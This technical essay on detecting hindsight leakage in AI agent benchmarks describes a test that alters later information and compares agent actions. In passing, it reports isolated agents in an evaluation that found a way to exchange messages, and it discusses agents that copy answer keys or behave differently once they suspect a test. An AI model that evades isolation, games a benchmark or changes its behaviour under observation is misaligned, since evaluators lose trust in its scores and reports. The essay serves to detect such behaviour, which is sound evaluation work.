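A tree could represent the example with two fixes, but changing who knows what can require a different tree. Heymann and Lanctot show this with rock-paper-scissors. Alice moves first in the tree if Bob can see her choice, and Bob moves first if Alice can see his. In product form, the nine combinations of choices stay the same and only the cells change. One product-form model can therefore represent both the declared version of a benchmark, in which the agent acts before the fix's author, and the actual version, in which the agent can act after reading the fix.

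Some theories build the flow of information into the game tree. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025), for instance, uses "adapted" choices, which depend only on what has been revealed so far. This works for analyzing games in which everyone obeys the rules. But an evaluator has to describe an agent that may be breaking the rules, and a model that permits only adapted choices cannot represent a strategy that breaks them.

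Product form also doesn't need a clock. To represent simultaneous play in a tree, a modeller must arbitrarily choose who moves first and then hide that move from the other player. In product form, the modeller only has to specify that neither player observes the other. Clock time would often be misleading for benchmarks anyway, because an agent might run in 2026 on a task set in 2019, with tools from various years.

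The drawback of product form is that a modeller has to check playability, which a tree guarantees. Trees are also better for following a game step by step, as Heymann and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 paper. A tree would work just as well for a single agent with a fixed sequence of steps and no doubt about what the agent can see at each step.

### Parallel agents

Benchmarks often run many agents at once, usually on the stated assumption that none of them observes the others. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation found a way to exchange messages.

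Such communication can cause hindsight leakage even if each agent's own files contain nothing from after its task's date. Suppose two tasks come from the same project, one set in March 2019 and the other in June, and the project fixed the March bug in April. The agent with the June task legitimately has the April fix in its copy of the code. If both agents can write to a shared folder, the fix can reach the agent with the March task. An auditor who inspected each copy of the code separately would miss the leak.

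Two agents that exchange messages can be modelled without a loop by treating each step as a separate decision maker. For example, one agent's fourth step may depend on the other's second step, and the other's fifth step on that fourth step. Treating each whole agent as a single decision maker would seem to create a loop like the one between Alice and Bob. Which message arrives first can depend on how long each command takes, so the steps may have no fixed order. In that case, the model is causal but not sequential. Differences in speed are part of the state of Nature, as are the other chance events in the run.

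### Agents that sample and forget

Language models usually sample each piece of text from a probability distribution, so an agent can act differently in two identical situations. In game theory, a player with a mixed strategy picks a complete plan at random before the game and then follows it, while a player with a behavioural strategy randomises at every decision. An agent that draws independent random numbers at each step has a behavioural strategy.

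For behavioural strategies, the 2020 paper requires the probability of each action to be constant on every cell. In the example with two fixes, an agent may submit A 70% of the time after the first bug report, as long as that probability is the same whether the later fix is A or B. One run can therefore end in A and another in B without violating the requirement.

Harold Kuhn proved in 1953, for games on trees, that mixed and behavioural strategies are equally powerful if the player has perfect recall. Every mixed strategy then has a behavioural strategy that gives the same outcome probabilities, whatever the other players do. Heymann and colleagues prove this theorem for games in product form, including games with infinitely many actions. They also prove that a player without perfect recall can have mixed strategies that no behavioural strategy reproduces.

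An AI agent's recall depends on its context, the text that the model receives at each step. If the context always contains the whole trajectory, the agent has perfect recall. By Kuhn's theorem, the probabilities are then the same whether the harness fixes all the random numbers at the start or draws new ones at each step. An evaluator can stop such a run partway and continue it several times with new random numbers, and the continuations will have the same frequencies as in complete runs that reached that point with the same trajectory.

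Long runs often exceed the space available, and the harness then deletes or summarises older text. Suppose an agent has to choose between designs A and B in one step and write the documentation in another, and the harness removes every trace of the choice between the two steps. If the agent randomises once before the run, it can choose A both times in half of the runs and B both times in the other half. It cannot do this if it randomises separately at each step. If it picks A with probability p in one step and q in the other, the two choices disagree with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which is zero only if the agent always picks A in both steps or always picks B in both.

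So if the two steps always agree, but on A in some runs and B in others, something missing from the context must connect them. It may be a file that the evaluator overlooked, or random numbers that the harness reused. Reused random numbers contain no information about the future, so a correlation they cause is not evidence of hindsight leakage. An evaluator can include them in the state of Nature and declare that the agent may depend on them. But restarting the run halfway with new random numbers would break the connection, and the continuations would no longer have the same frequencies as complete runs.

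Deleting leaked information from an agent's context does not undo the leak either. An agent may read the adopted fix in its third step and use it to edit the right file. Even if the harness then deletes the fix from the context, the edited file remains, and the agent's later actions still depend on the fix through that file. An evaluator who examined only the context of the final step would miss the leak.

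## What counts as known at decision time

"Whatever was known at decision time" is too vague to serve as a declared information map. The benchmark's builder has to decide when each piece of information became known, to whom, and whether the agent's tools could have found it. These choices can change the verdict on a run.

### Availability time and reference time

Suppose a statistics office publishes a first-quarter growth figure of 0.4% in May and revises it to 0.9% in August. Both numbers describe January to March, so they have the same reference time. They became knowable in May and August, which are their availability times. An agent acting in April should have neither number, even though the quarter is over. In June it may use 0.4% but not 0.9%.

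In Fonseca's model of trading pipelines, only the availability time determines whether a decision may use a value. A program could copy the August figure into a table dated June, but the copy would still depend on a number that nobody knew until August. Fonseca's checker therefore finds the latest availability time among a value's inputs and ignores the date on the label. It assumes that the dates supplied with the original data are correct, so it cannot detect errors in them.

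*Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) reports that US agencies revise a figure for real GDP 10.3 times on average, one for payroll employment 12.9 times, and one for the unemployment rate 1.9 times. A vintage is a dataset as it stood on a particular date. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) uses the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's archive of vintages, which preserves both the first releases and the later revisions. Company accounts can be harder to reconstruct. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) mentions that in 2002 Enron drastically changed its earnings for 1998–2001, and that many data providers no longer report the original values.

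The correct answer must also be tied to a specific vintage. The answer to "Did the economy grow by more than 0.5% in the first quarter?" is no in May and yes in August. An agent acting in June can look up the answer if the question concerns the first release, but has to forecast a revision if it concerns the August figure. *MACROCAST* (2026) presents a model that forecasts US economic data from the vintage available at the time. The paper scores each forecast against the vintage released about six months after the target date. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) proposes forecasting specific vintages, which would separate uncertainty about the first release from uncertainty about its revision.

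Telling a language model which vintage to use may not be enough. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to recall the first published figures for US GDP growth. Its answers resembled a weighted average of the first published figures (about two thirds) and the revised ones (about one third).

### Three standards

"Could have known" can mean at least three things. Under an existence standard, information counts as known if it existed somewhere at decision time. Under a retrieval standard, it counts only if one of the agent's tools would have returned it then. Under a permission standard, it counts if the benchmark's rules allow the agent to use it.

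*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* uses a version of the existence standard that dates each claim by when it became publicly knowable. This rule also covers whatever someone could derive from public knowledge, but it excludes private documents, which a literal reading of "existed somewhere" would include.

The retrieval standard is usually stricter than the existence standard, because a page can exist without any search tool ranking it high enough for the agent to see it. *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (2026) studies search systems that learn from earlier queries and from feedback on their results. Systems that also learned from queries after the date in question had recall (the share of relevant documents found) 4.11 to 9.58 points higher than systems that learned only from queries up to that date. When related queries came close together, ten later queries were enough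 to raise recall by 0.65 to 1.36 points. The simulation assumed that users always click on the right result, so real search engines may gain less. Still, a builder who freezes a collection of documents and searches it with today's system has met only the existence standard.

A more reliable way to meet the retrieval standard is to record what the tools return while the outcome is still open. *ForecastGym* (2026) recorded results from four commercial search services every two days for 150 prediction-market questions. Searching afterwards with a date filter is a poor substitute, because *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found that such filters let later material through. In *ForecastGym*, the choice of search service could shift the same model's Brier score by as much as 0.043, a larger difference than the one between models, so a map that allows "web search"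 should name the service.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) gives agents about 20 million saved news documents, each with its capture date. A capture date proves that a page existed by then, but not that a search engine of the time would have returned it. The benchmark also includes 684 saved versions of Wikipedia articles. Its builders chose these articles when they wrote the questions, based on the people and topics mentioned in each question and its sources. A forecaster at the time would have had to work out which articles were relevant.

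Rules can be stricter than either of the other standards. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives forecasting models only news articles from at least a month before the question resolves. Rules can also allow information that a builder might otherwise withhold. Paleka and colleagues suggest showing forecasters the past predictions of human crowds and measuring how much the forecasters improve on those predictions.

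The test must use the permission standard, because a declared information map is a set of rules about what the agent may see. The other two standards help a builder decide what those rules should be. If the score is meant to measure foresight, the rules must exclude anything that became public after decision time. If it is also meant to show how well the agent would have done with a particular search engine on that date, the rules must also apply the retrieval standard.

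### Hard cases

The table applies the standards literally to four cases.

| Case | Did it exist somewhere? | Would a tool have returned it? | Should the rules allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In May, the date of a November election | Yes | Yes, if the tool covered the announcement | Yes |
| In May, a report written in April but published in June | Yes | No | Only if the agent plays an insider |
| A fact that follows from public evidence but that nobody has stated | No | No, only the evidence | Yes, if they allow the evidence |
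| In June, the August revision of a first-quarter figure | No | No | No |

**Scheduled events.** The date of an event can be known long before its outcome, but schedules can change. The US employment report for December 2014 came out on 9 January 2015, later than usual. Crane and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to imagine that it was the end of a particular working day and to name the latest month with published figures. For imagined dates in early January 2015, before the report came out, the model confidently named December. They repeated this for 13 economic indicators over 60 weeks. On 20.2% of days, more than half of the model's answers for at least one indicator named a figure that was not yet out. An information map should therefore use archived records of actual release dates rather than the usual schedule or the model's memory of it.

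A leak can also be hard to prove when an event was planned in advance. Paleka and colleagues told GPT-4o that its knowledge ended in November 2023, one month later than its stated cutoff. The model then gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, 15 November, which officials had announced only on 8 November. But in October newspapers had already discussed a possible visit, so the model could have guessed the date.

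**Unpublished documents.** A document's own date can be misleading. The April report would pass a filter that removes everything dated after May, although the public could not read it until June. Similarly, a programmer can save a code change on a private computer in April and publish it in June, and the project's history may still show the April date.

**Deducible facts.** A football team that leads its league by ten points with three matches left has already won the league, since a win is worth three points, even if no newspaper has reported it. In product form, an agent that can see the league table and knows the rules can use this fact without a separate rule allowing it. Every configuration in the agent's cell has the same champion, so the event "this team wins the league" already belongs to its information field. The agent may also act on a strong but uncertain inference, because the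 evidence is in its field even though the event is not.

Information fields do not account for how hard a deduction is. The product of two large primes determines its factors, so the factors count as known once the product is published, even if nobody can calculate them. This is a serious problem for benchmarks whose answers are mathematical facts.

### Leaks that have nothing to do with time

Suppose an agent has to calculate 17 × 23, and a file on its disk contains the answer, 391. If the agent copies the answer, the benchmark has a leak. Comparing scenarios cannot reveal this leak, because 17 × 23 is 391 in every scenario. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* gives timeless truths an availability time of minus infinity. This rule is sensible for forecasts, its intended use, but it means that a copied mathematical answer never counts as a leak.

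The file's contents could differ even though the product is fixed, so the state of Nature can include a coordinate for what the grader's answer key contains. The configurations then combine every question with every possible key, including wrong ones. Under the benchmark's assumptions, the agent cannot see the key, so the agent's declared field does not separate configurations that differ only in this coordinate. The non-anticipativity constraint therefore requires the agent to give the same answer to a given question whatever the key contains.

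| Contents of the key | Submission of an agent that calculates | Submission of an agent that copies |
|---|---|---|
| 391 | 391 | 391 |
| 371 | 391 | 371 |

An agent violates the constraint if it copies the answer from the key instead of calculating it. A correct key alone can't reveal this, because an agent that copies and one that calculates would submit the same answer. The wrong key should be plausible. If it gave 390 as the product of two odd numbers, an agent that would otherwise copy could notice that the product must be odd, reject the key, and calculate the answer.

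An evaluator has to compare the submissions here because the marks can be misleading. A grader using the wrong key would fail an agent that calculated correctly and pass one that copied. To get valid marks as well, the evaluator can keep a correct key where the agent cannot reach it.

The same method works for other fixed answers, including keys that an agent finds online. If the key to a multiple-choice test lists only the letters of the correct options, the evaluator can change a letter in the key without changing the question or its options. The evaluator has to vary a copy of the answer that the agent should not see, whatever the question is about.

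### Questions written with hindsight

The task itself can also contain hindsight. Xu and colleagues distinguish the evidence available at decision time from the query, which specifies the question, its deadline and the form of the answer. Their measurability condition applies to the forecast but not to the query. A question writer who knows the outcome can therefore reveal it through the choice or wording of the question. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage.

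Knowing that a question can already be graded can reveal its answer. In one example from the literature, a time traveller from 2035 asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040 and intends to grade the answer. The answer must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2040. Another example from the same source is a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 can conclude that she did not, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

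Paleka and colleagues found such questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues, who had selected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. A question with that deadline could resolve so early only if the answer was yes. A forecaster who estimated a probability of 30% from the evidence would have a squared error of 0.49, while one who noticed how the questions had been selected could answer 100% and have an error of zero. At least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset had resolved early in this way. In another dataset, by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% of the questions were trivial once a forecaster knew that they had already resolved.

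Questions generated from news articles have a different problem, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. One question in Dai and colleagues' dataset is whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand. From the evidence alone, a forecaster should give it a very low probability, but the strange detail suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are overly specific, though they call this judgement subjective.

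They also tested how well the answers could be predicted from the questions alone. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on earlier questions and tested it on later ones, without any news articles. On Dai and colleagues' four-option questions, its accuracy reached 80%, compared with 25% for random guessing. On similar questions that Paleka and colleagues generated with a newer model and better instructions, accuracy was still 55%. On questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, it was 55% and 59%, respectively. A result above chance does not prove that a question's author used hindsight, since some kinds of event are easier to predict than others. But a model with no information about the events should not get 80% on questions that require foresight.

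### Why the agent can pass

With questions like these, an agent can satisfy the constraint at every step and still get an inflated score. Suppose it answers yes whenever a question contains a strangely specific detail. The prompt is part of its declared information, so it may answer different prompts differently. It always gives the same answer to the same prompt and evidence, so its strategy is constant on every declared cell.

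The violation happens earlier, when the author writes the question. The benchmark treats the question as if someone had posed it at decision time, before the outcome, but the author wrote it after reading about the outcome in a newspaper. If nobody had found a body in Detroit, there would have been no article and no question. The author is therefore a decision maker whose actual field contains the outcome, although the declared field contains only the past.

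The remedy is to apply the same constraint to the author. Let q(w) be the complete list of questions, including their wording and deadlines, that the author would produce in scenario w. The requirement is:

**If scenarios w and w′ agree up to decision time, then q(w) = q(w′).**

If the author meets this condition, and the agent and its tools use only their declared fields, the outcome can affect the marks but not the forecasts. If the agent samples its forecasts, the outcome cannot affect the probability of each possible forecast.

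The simplest way to meet the condition is to write the questions before anyone knows the outcomes. Questions generated from templates can also meet it, even when they are written afterwards. ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting questions, uses templates such as whether a particular share will close higher on one date than on another. The question does not depend on what the price did, as long as the builder chooses the shares and dates without using later information. Paleka and colleagues found fewer obvious leaks in ForecastBench than in other benchmarks, but they criticise the narrow range of its templates.

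Other remedies are only partial. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if the evaluator could already have confirmed every possible answer. This removes the question about 2036, but not the one about the trash can. Some builders add a slightly altered copy of each question with the opposite answer, so that always answering yes no longer works. But the details still come from an article about what happened, so the questions remain too specific.

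Automatic editing has similar limits. Chandak and colleagues used a language model to generate questions from about 248,000 news articles. Although they instructed the model not to include the answer in the question, over 40% of the questions they selected contained it. A second model rewrote or rejected about 90% of these, and a search for the exact answer removed the rest. A model trained on the edited questions improved at forecasting, while one trained on the unedited questions got worse.

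A question can still reveal something about the outcome without containing its answer. One example from Chandak and colleagues is the question of who will become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, which presupposes that parliament will confirm someone by then. Parliament had scheduled a vote, so someone could have written the question beforehand. But a model generated it from a news report of 17 July, and we can't tell from the wording whether the date came from the schedule or from the result.

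News reports can also be late. If a July article describes something that happened in May, a question based on it may look like a forecast even though June articles already contain the answer. For their final test, Chandak and colleagues had a model with web access find the earliest date on which each question could have been resolved, and kept only questions where this date was after May 2025.

It is hard to say how much logical leakage has distorted published results. Paleka and colleagues have not proved that correcting the faults they found would lower the reported performance of language models. Easy questions may help all models equally and leave their ranking unchanged, or the clues may help some models more than others.

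### Selection by hindsight

A builder's choice of what to include can bring hindsight into a benchmark even if no text mentions the future. Suppose a stock exchange lists ten firms at the start of a year. Over the year, shares in eight of them gain 10%, and the other two go bankrupt, leaving their shares worthless. An investor who put the same amount into each firm would lose 12%, since (8 × 10 − 2 × 100) / 10 = −12. But if the builder uses the list from the end of the year, it contains only the eight survivors, and an agent that picks from it at random gains 10% without any skill.

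This is survivorship bias. Kong and colleagues point out that it raises the average score whenever the missing firms would have done worse than the others. Only 1.2% of the papers they reviewed discuss it. They recommend that benchmarks include every firm that existed at decision time, even if it later failed.

In product form, the list is an action of the builder. When two scenarios share the same past but differ in later bankruptcies, the builder produces different lists, which violates the constraint. The agent's picks then also depend on later bankruptcies, even though the agent sees only the list. Fonseca detected a leak of this kind by comparing two runs, but this works only if changing the future also changes the list. If the builder supplies the list as a fixed file, both runs contain the same survivors and the comparison misses the leak.

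Failed firms can also disappear from question sets. Paleka and colleagues describe a company that closes in early 2025. In 2024, someone could reasonably have asked about its revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and the correct answer would have been zero. But newspapers write less about a company after it closes, so a system that generates questions from the news is unlikely to produce that question.

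Coding benchmarks also select tasks by hindsight. SWE-bench uses only reports that led to accepted changes, so an agent that recognises the format can infer that the maintainers acted on the report. A programmer who read the same report when it arrived could not be sure of this, because maintainers reject some reports and leave others open. If the score should measure only how well an agent carries out changes that maintainers wanted, the builder can state in the task that the report led to an accepted change. To also measure whether the agent can tell which reports deserve a change, the benchmark needs to include reports that led to none.

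## The test: change the future and see whether the action changes

An evaluator can check an agent for hindsight by running it twice from the same point, with two different versions of what happened afterwards. If the agent acts differently and chance does not explain the difference, later information has reached it. Fonseca defines the underlying property, look-ahead-freedom, for data pipelines that make trading decisions. Two sets of input data agree up to time t if every item that was available by t is identical in both, including every entry in any store that the pipeline can search. Everything that became available after t may differ. A pipeline is look-ahead-free if the following holds for every t and every such pair of inputs:

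**If inputs I and I′ agree on everything available by t, then the decision at t is the same under I and I′.**

The statistics office revised its growth figure from 0.4% to 0.9% in August. To test a program that trades in June, the evaluator changes only the 0.9%, say to 0.1%, and runs the program again. If the program buys in one run and sells in the other, it must have used the August figure. Fonseca ran this comparison on market data, changing every item that became available after a sampled date and recomputing the decision. The comparison identified programs that used restated company accounts and programs that dated accounts by the period they covered instead of by their publication date.

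### Non-interference

Look-ahead-freedom is a form of non-interference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982 as a definition of security for computers that handle both secret and public data. Security researchers call the secret inputs "high" and the public ones "low". Non-interference requires that nothing the high users do influences what the low users see afterwards (Rushby, 1992, *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*).

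Under Rushby's formal definition, a machine is secure if deleting all the high users' commands from any sequence of commands doesn't change the result of the next low command. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, use a version that compares two runs, which must have the same low outputs if they have the same low inputs.

For a deterministic machine, the two versions are equivalent. If two sequences have the same low inputs, deleting the high inputs turns both into the same shortened sequence. Under Rushby's definition, each gives the same output as the shortened sequence, so their outputs match. Conversely, a sequence and its shortened form have the same low inputs, so the two-run version requires them to give the same output.

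An evaluator can either delete information from the future or replace it. Replacing it usually gives a clearer result, because an agent that copies whichever fix it finds will submit a different fix in each run. If the evaluator deletes a project's later history, an agent that looks for it and finds nothing may change its plans in ways that are hard to interpret.

### The same constraint in other words

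Fonseca's "high" inputs are data from the future, and the "low" output is the decision. Look-ahead-freedom is therefore the same as the non-anticipativity constraint in stochastic programming. Let a scenario w be one complete set of input data. Two scenarios w and w′ agree up to t exactly when all their data available by t are the same, and the constraint x(t,w) = x(t,w′) then requires the same decision at t in both.

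| Computer security | Stochastic programming | Agent benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Low inputs | Events up to time t | The admissible past |
| High inputs | Events after time t | A later fix, result or revision |
| Low output | The decision at t | The agent's action |
| Two runs with the same low inputs | Two scenarios in one bundle | Two runs from the same frozen state |

For Heymann and colleagues, a decision maker's information field takes the place of the date.

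Fonseca's definition covers any later data, whereas a scenario tree contains only the futures that a modeller chose to include, usually because they seemed possible. A program whose earlier actions change only if a share price later becomes negative would violate Fonseca's definition, but it would satisfy the constraint on a tree with no negative prices.

### Running the test

For an agent, the procedure has five steps:

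1. Declare the information map for every source the agent can reach.
2. Freeze the state at t. This includes the files, installed packages, stored search results and system clock, as well as the agent's context if it has already started work.
3. Make two copies of this state and alter only what comes later, so that each copy contains a different future.
4. Run the agent from the frozen state in each copy.
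5. Compare the actions.

The evaluator has to alter the future consistently in every place it appears. If a fix appears in the project's later history, its release notes and a downloadable package, changing only the history leaves the original fix in the other two places. An agent that downloads the package will then act the same way in both runs, and the evaluator will miss the leak. If the agent's action changes when every copy is altered, the evaluator can then alter one copy at a time to find where the leak enters. This does not reveal leaks through the model's weights, which are the same in both runs.

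Before seeing the results, the evaluator also needs to choose a rule for when two actions count as the same. Two programs can differ in every variable name and still make the same repair. If a person or another model judges whether the actions match, the judge should not know which future each program came from.

### Agents that sample

If an agent samples its actions, a single pair of runs is not enough, because the constraint applies to the probabilities of those actions. Tschantz and colleagues call the corresponding security property probabilistic non-interference, which requires equal low inputs to lead to equal distributions of low outputs.

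A stepwise version is more useful for agents. *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2026) attributes it to Gray. Given the low inputs and outputs so far, the probability of the next low output must not depend on the high inputs so far. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) likewise lets this probability depend on the low history but not on the high history. For an agent with two possible futures, w and w′, the condition becomes:

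**P(next action | past, earlier actions, w) = P(next action | past, earlier actions, w′).**

The condition includes the agent's earlier actions because runs diverge by chance. If the agent happens to open the source code in one run and the documentation in another, it may legitimately do different things next.

The evaluator should hold the earlier actions fixed, but not the tools' replies. Suppose the agent's third action is to search the project's history, and the reply contains the later fix. If the evaluator pasted this reply into both runs, the agent would read the same fix in both, and comparing them would not reveal the leak. The evaluator should instead repeat the three actions in each copy and let the tools reply from that copy. Replies that depend only on the admissible past will be the same in both copies, apart from any randomness in the tools.

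An evaluator can compare complete runs first and look at individual steps only after finding a difference. The probability of a whole sequence of actions is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it, so if the future affects none of these probabilities, it can't affect their product. Comparing only the final submissions is a weaker test, because the future may affect intermediate steps without affecting the submission.

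### A worked example

Suppose a user reports that a program accepts 31 February as a date, but does not say what the program should do instead. Fix A rejects the date, and fix B changes it to the last day of February. The evaluator makes one copy of the task in which the project later adopted A and another in which it adopted B, then runs the agent 40 times in each. The agent submits A in 30 runs in the first copy and 18 in the second.

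The difference is 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30. Over both copies, the agent submitted A in 48 of 80 runs, or 60%. If the future made no difference, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.6 × 0.4 × (1/40 + 1/40)) ≈ 0.110, so the observed difference is about 2.7 standard errors (z ≈ 2.7). Under a normal approximation, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, with probability p ≈ 0.006. This is good evidence of a leak, but the size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.10 to 0.50.

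Tschantz and colleagues recommend permutation tests, which do not rely on such approximations. The evaluator shuffles the labels "first copy" and "second copy" among the 80 results and recalculates the difference. The p-value is the share of all possible shufflings that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. Here it is about 0.012, so the result is significant at the 5% level by either method, but at the 1% level only by the approximation.

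This test is valid only if nothing except the future differs systematically between the two groups. If the evaluator finished all the runs in one copy before starting the other, and the provider updated the model in between, the update could cause a difference between the groups. Assigning the runs to the two copies in random order prevents this. Tschantz and colleagues describe another check, from research on Google's advertisements. Researchers posed as one visitor twice and as a different visitor once, to measure how much the advertisements varied even when the visitor stayed the same. An evaluator can similarly compare two groups of 40 runs, both in the first copy. A large difference between these groups would suggest a fault in the experiment.

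Runs can also affect each other. In an experiment by Tschantz and colleagues, a web browser running alone received 37 different advertisements, while one running alongside seven others received 25. AI agents running in parallel may affect each other by sharing a cache or competing for a tool. Permutation tests remain valid despite such effects, which is one reason Tschantz and colleagues prefer them.

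The result applies only to the two futures the evaluator chose. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) measures interference by the largest difference in output probabilities over all pairs of runs with the same low inputs. The agent in the example may react more strongly to a third fix, so 0.30 is an estimate of a lower bound on the largest difference.

### How many runs the test needs

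Small effects are expensive to detect. Suppose the agent submits A 60% of the time under one future and 50% under the other. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% level, which statisticians call 80% power. The standard formula gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385

runs in each copy, or 770 in total. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. With only 40 runs in each copy, the chance of detecting this difference would be about 15%. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the cost, so telling 50% from 55% takes about 1,560 runs in each copy.

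*FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for financial agents, reports that Anthropic's Claude Code cost $2.24 per session. At that price, 770 runs of a single task would cost about $1,725.

The evaluator needs fewer runs if copied information is easy to recognise. In a coding task, the evaluator can give a function in the later fix an unusual name that the agent is very unlikely to invent. If the agent uses this name in six of ten runs, and in none of ten runs where the later fix uses another name, an exact test gives p ≈ 0.011. This method detects copying, but it won't detect an agent that reads the fix and then writes its own version.

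### Testing many tasks

A benchmark with 500 tasks needs 500 such comparisons. With a 5% threshold, about 25 would be false alarms even if no task leaked, so the evaluator has to correct for the number of tests.

The Holm–Bonferroni method, which Cao and colleagues use to compare agents, limits the chance of even one false alarm. It sorts the p-values from the m tests from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Fonseca uses, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged tests. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and flags the tests with the k smallest p-values.

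Suppose five tasks have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.04 and 0.30. Holm–Bonferroni flags the first two, because 0.021 is above the third threshold of 0.05/3 ≈ 0.017. Benjamini–Hochberg flags the first four. An evaluator who wants to publish a list of leaking tasks should use Holm–Bonferroni, while a builder looking for tasks to inspect can use Benjamini–Hochberg and tolerate a few false alarms. In a benchmark of 500 tasks, Holm–Bonferroni flags nothing unless the smallest p-value is at most 0.0001, so the date example would not be flagged.

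Testing whether the benchmark leaks at all takes far fewer runs than finding out which tasks leak. Suppose each of the 500 tasks has two plausible fixes, and the agent runs once in each copy of every task, for 1,000 runs in total. In 360 tasks, it submits the same fix in both copies. In 90, it submits the fix that the project adopted in each copy, and in 50, it submits the opposite fix in each copy. Without a leak, the last two outcomes would be equally likely in every task, and a split at least as uneven as 90 to 50 would have a probability of about 0.001. The evaluator then knows that some tasks leak, but not which ones.

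### Why accuracy is not enough

Searching existing runs for actions that match the outcomes more often than the recorded evidence can explain would take less work than changing the future, but it can't establish a leak when the record of the past is incomplete, as it always is for real events. An archive of newspaper articles from May leaves out conversations, local reports and deleted web pages. The agent may have legitimately learned some of these unrecorded facts, for example from training data written before May, and some of the same facts may have influenced the outcome. The agent's actions and the outcomes would then be correlated because they share a cause in the past, even if the agent knew nothing about the future. A leak would also produce a correlation, so we can't tell from the runs alone which explanation is right.

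For example, take 200 companies with identical records in the evaluator's archive. There were merger rumours about 100 of them, but the archive doesn't include the rumours. Of those 100, 80 merge. Of the other 100, only 20 do. An agent that knows the rumours and predicts a merger only for the companies with rumours will be right in 160 of the 200 cases, or 80%. Anyone with only the archive could do no better than 50%. The agent looks as though it has seen the outcomes, but it has used only information from the past.

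In a closed environment, an evaluator can record every file and search result, but not what the model learned in training. Even a complete record would not solve the problem by itself, because history provides only one outcome for each past.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) proves a related result for forecasts about events from before a model's training cutoff. The observed error equals the error the model would have made without leakage, minus the improvement due to leakage. Forecasts and outcomes reveal only this difference. If the average Brier score is 0.15, the score without leakage could be anything from 0.15 to 1, so leakage could have lowered the score by anything from 0 to 0.85. Collecting more questions does not narrow this range.

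Zhang and Stadie also show that a common check for leakage can mislead. Many evaluators compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, and treat better scores on the older questions as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised any of the answers. Four of the five still did better on the older half of the questions. A model knows more about the world close to its cutoff, and this legitimate advantage can produce the same pattern of scores as leakage.

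An intervention solves the problem because the evaluator chooses which future appears in each copy, independently of rumours or anything else in the unrecorded past. If the evaluator swaps the later reports about the mergers, the agent that relies on rumours makes the same predictions, while an agent that reads the reports makes different ones. Tschantz and colleagues justify this kind of experiment by proving that a system has probabilistic interference exactly when the high inputs have a causal effect on the low outputs while the low inputs stay fixed.

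### Objections to altering the future

The test does not need a realistic alternative history. It works even though nobody knows what would have happened if the project had adopted fix B, and even if no competent maintainer would have chosen it. An agent that keeps to its declared information never sees the altered part, so it cannot react to how implausible it is, and any difference beyond chance is still a violation. Implausibility matters only because it can hide a leak, as it can with an answer key. An agent may read fix B, realise that it would break other code, and ignore it. Good alternatives include proposals that the project seriously considered and rejected or, for forecasts, outcomes that experts thought fairly likely at the time.

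An agent may also notice that someone has altered the later material, suspect a test and become more cautious. To notice this, it must have read something from after t, so a change in its behaviour is still evidence of a leak. Tschantz and colleagues make the same argument about Google, saying that if it treated suspected researchers differently, that would still prove that information had reached its advertising system, although ordinary users might never see the effect. Because an agent's caution may likewise appear only in tests, the size of the change may not show how much a leak helps the agent in ordinary runs.

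A more serious problem is that the agent may pass the test if it notices the alteration and stops using the later material. Comparing the real future with an altered one makes this more likely, because a model that remembers the real fix will find a contradiction only in the altered copy. The evaluator can reduce this imbalance by comparing two altered futures instead.

A further objection is that the agent's actions can affect the future. A large order changes the market price, and a treatment changes the course of an illness. In such cases the evaluator cannot swap one fixed future for another. The copies should instead differ in the rule that determines how the world responds after t. In product form, this rule is part of the state of Nature.

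The evaluator also has to move the decision time forward during the run. Suppose a clinical agent orders a blood test at noon and receives the result at one o'clock. The result may affect its decision at two o'clock but must not affect its decision at noon. If the two copies contain different results, the agent can legitimately prescribe different drugs in the afternoon, and an evaluator who compared only the final prescriptions would wrongly report a leak. To test the afternoon decision, both copies need the same blood result and different events after two o'clock. This complication does not arise for past elections or bug fixes, because the agent cannot change them.

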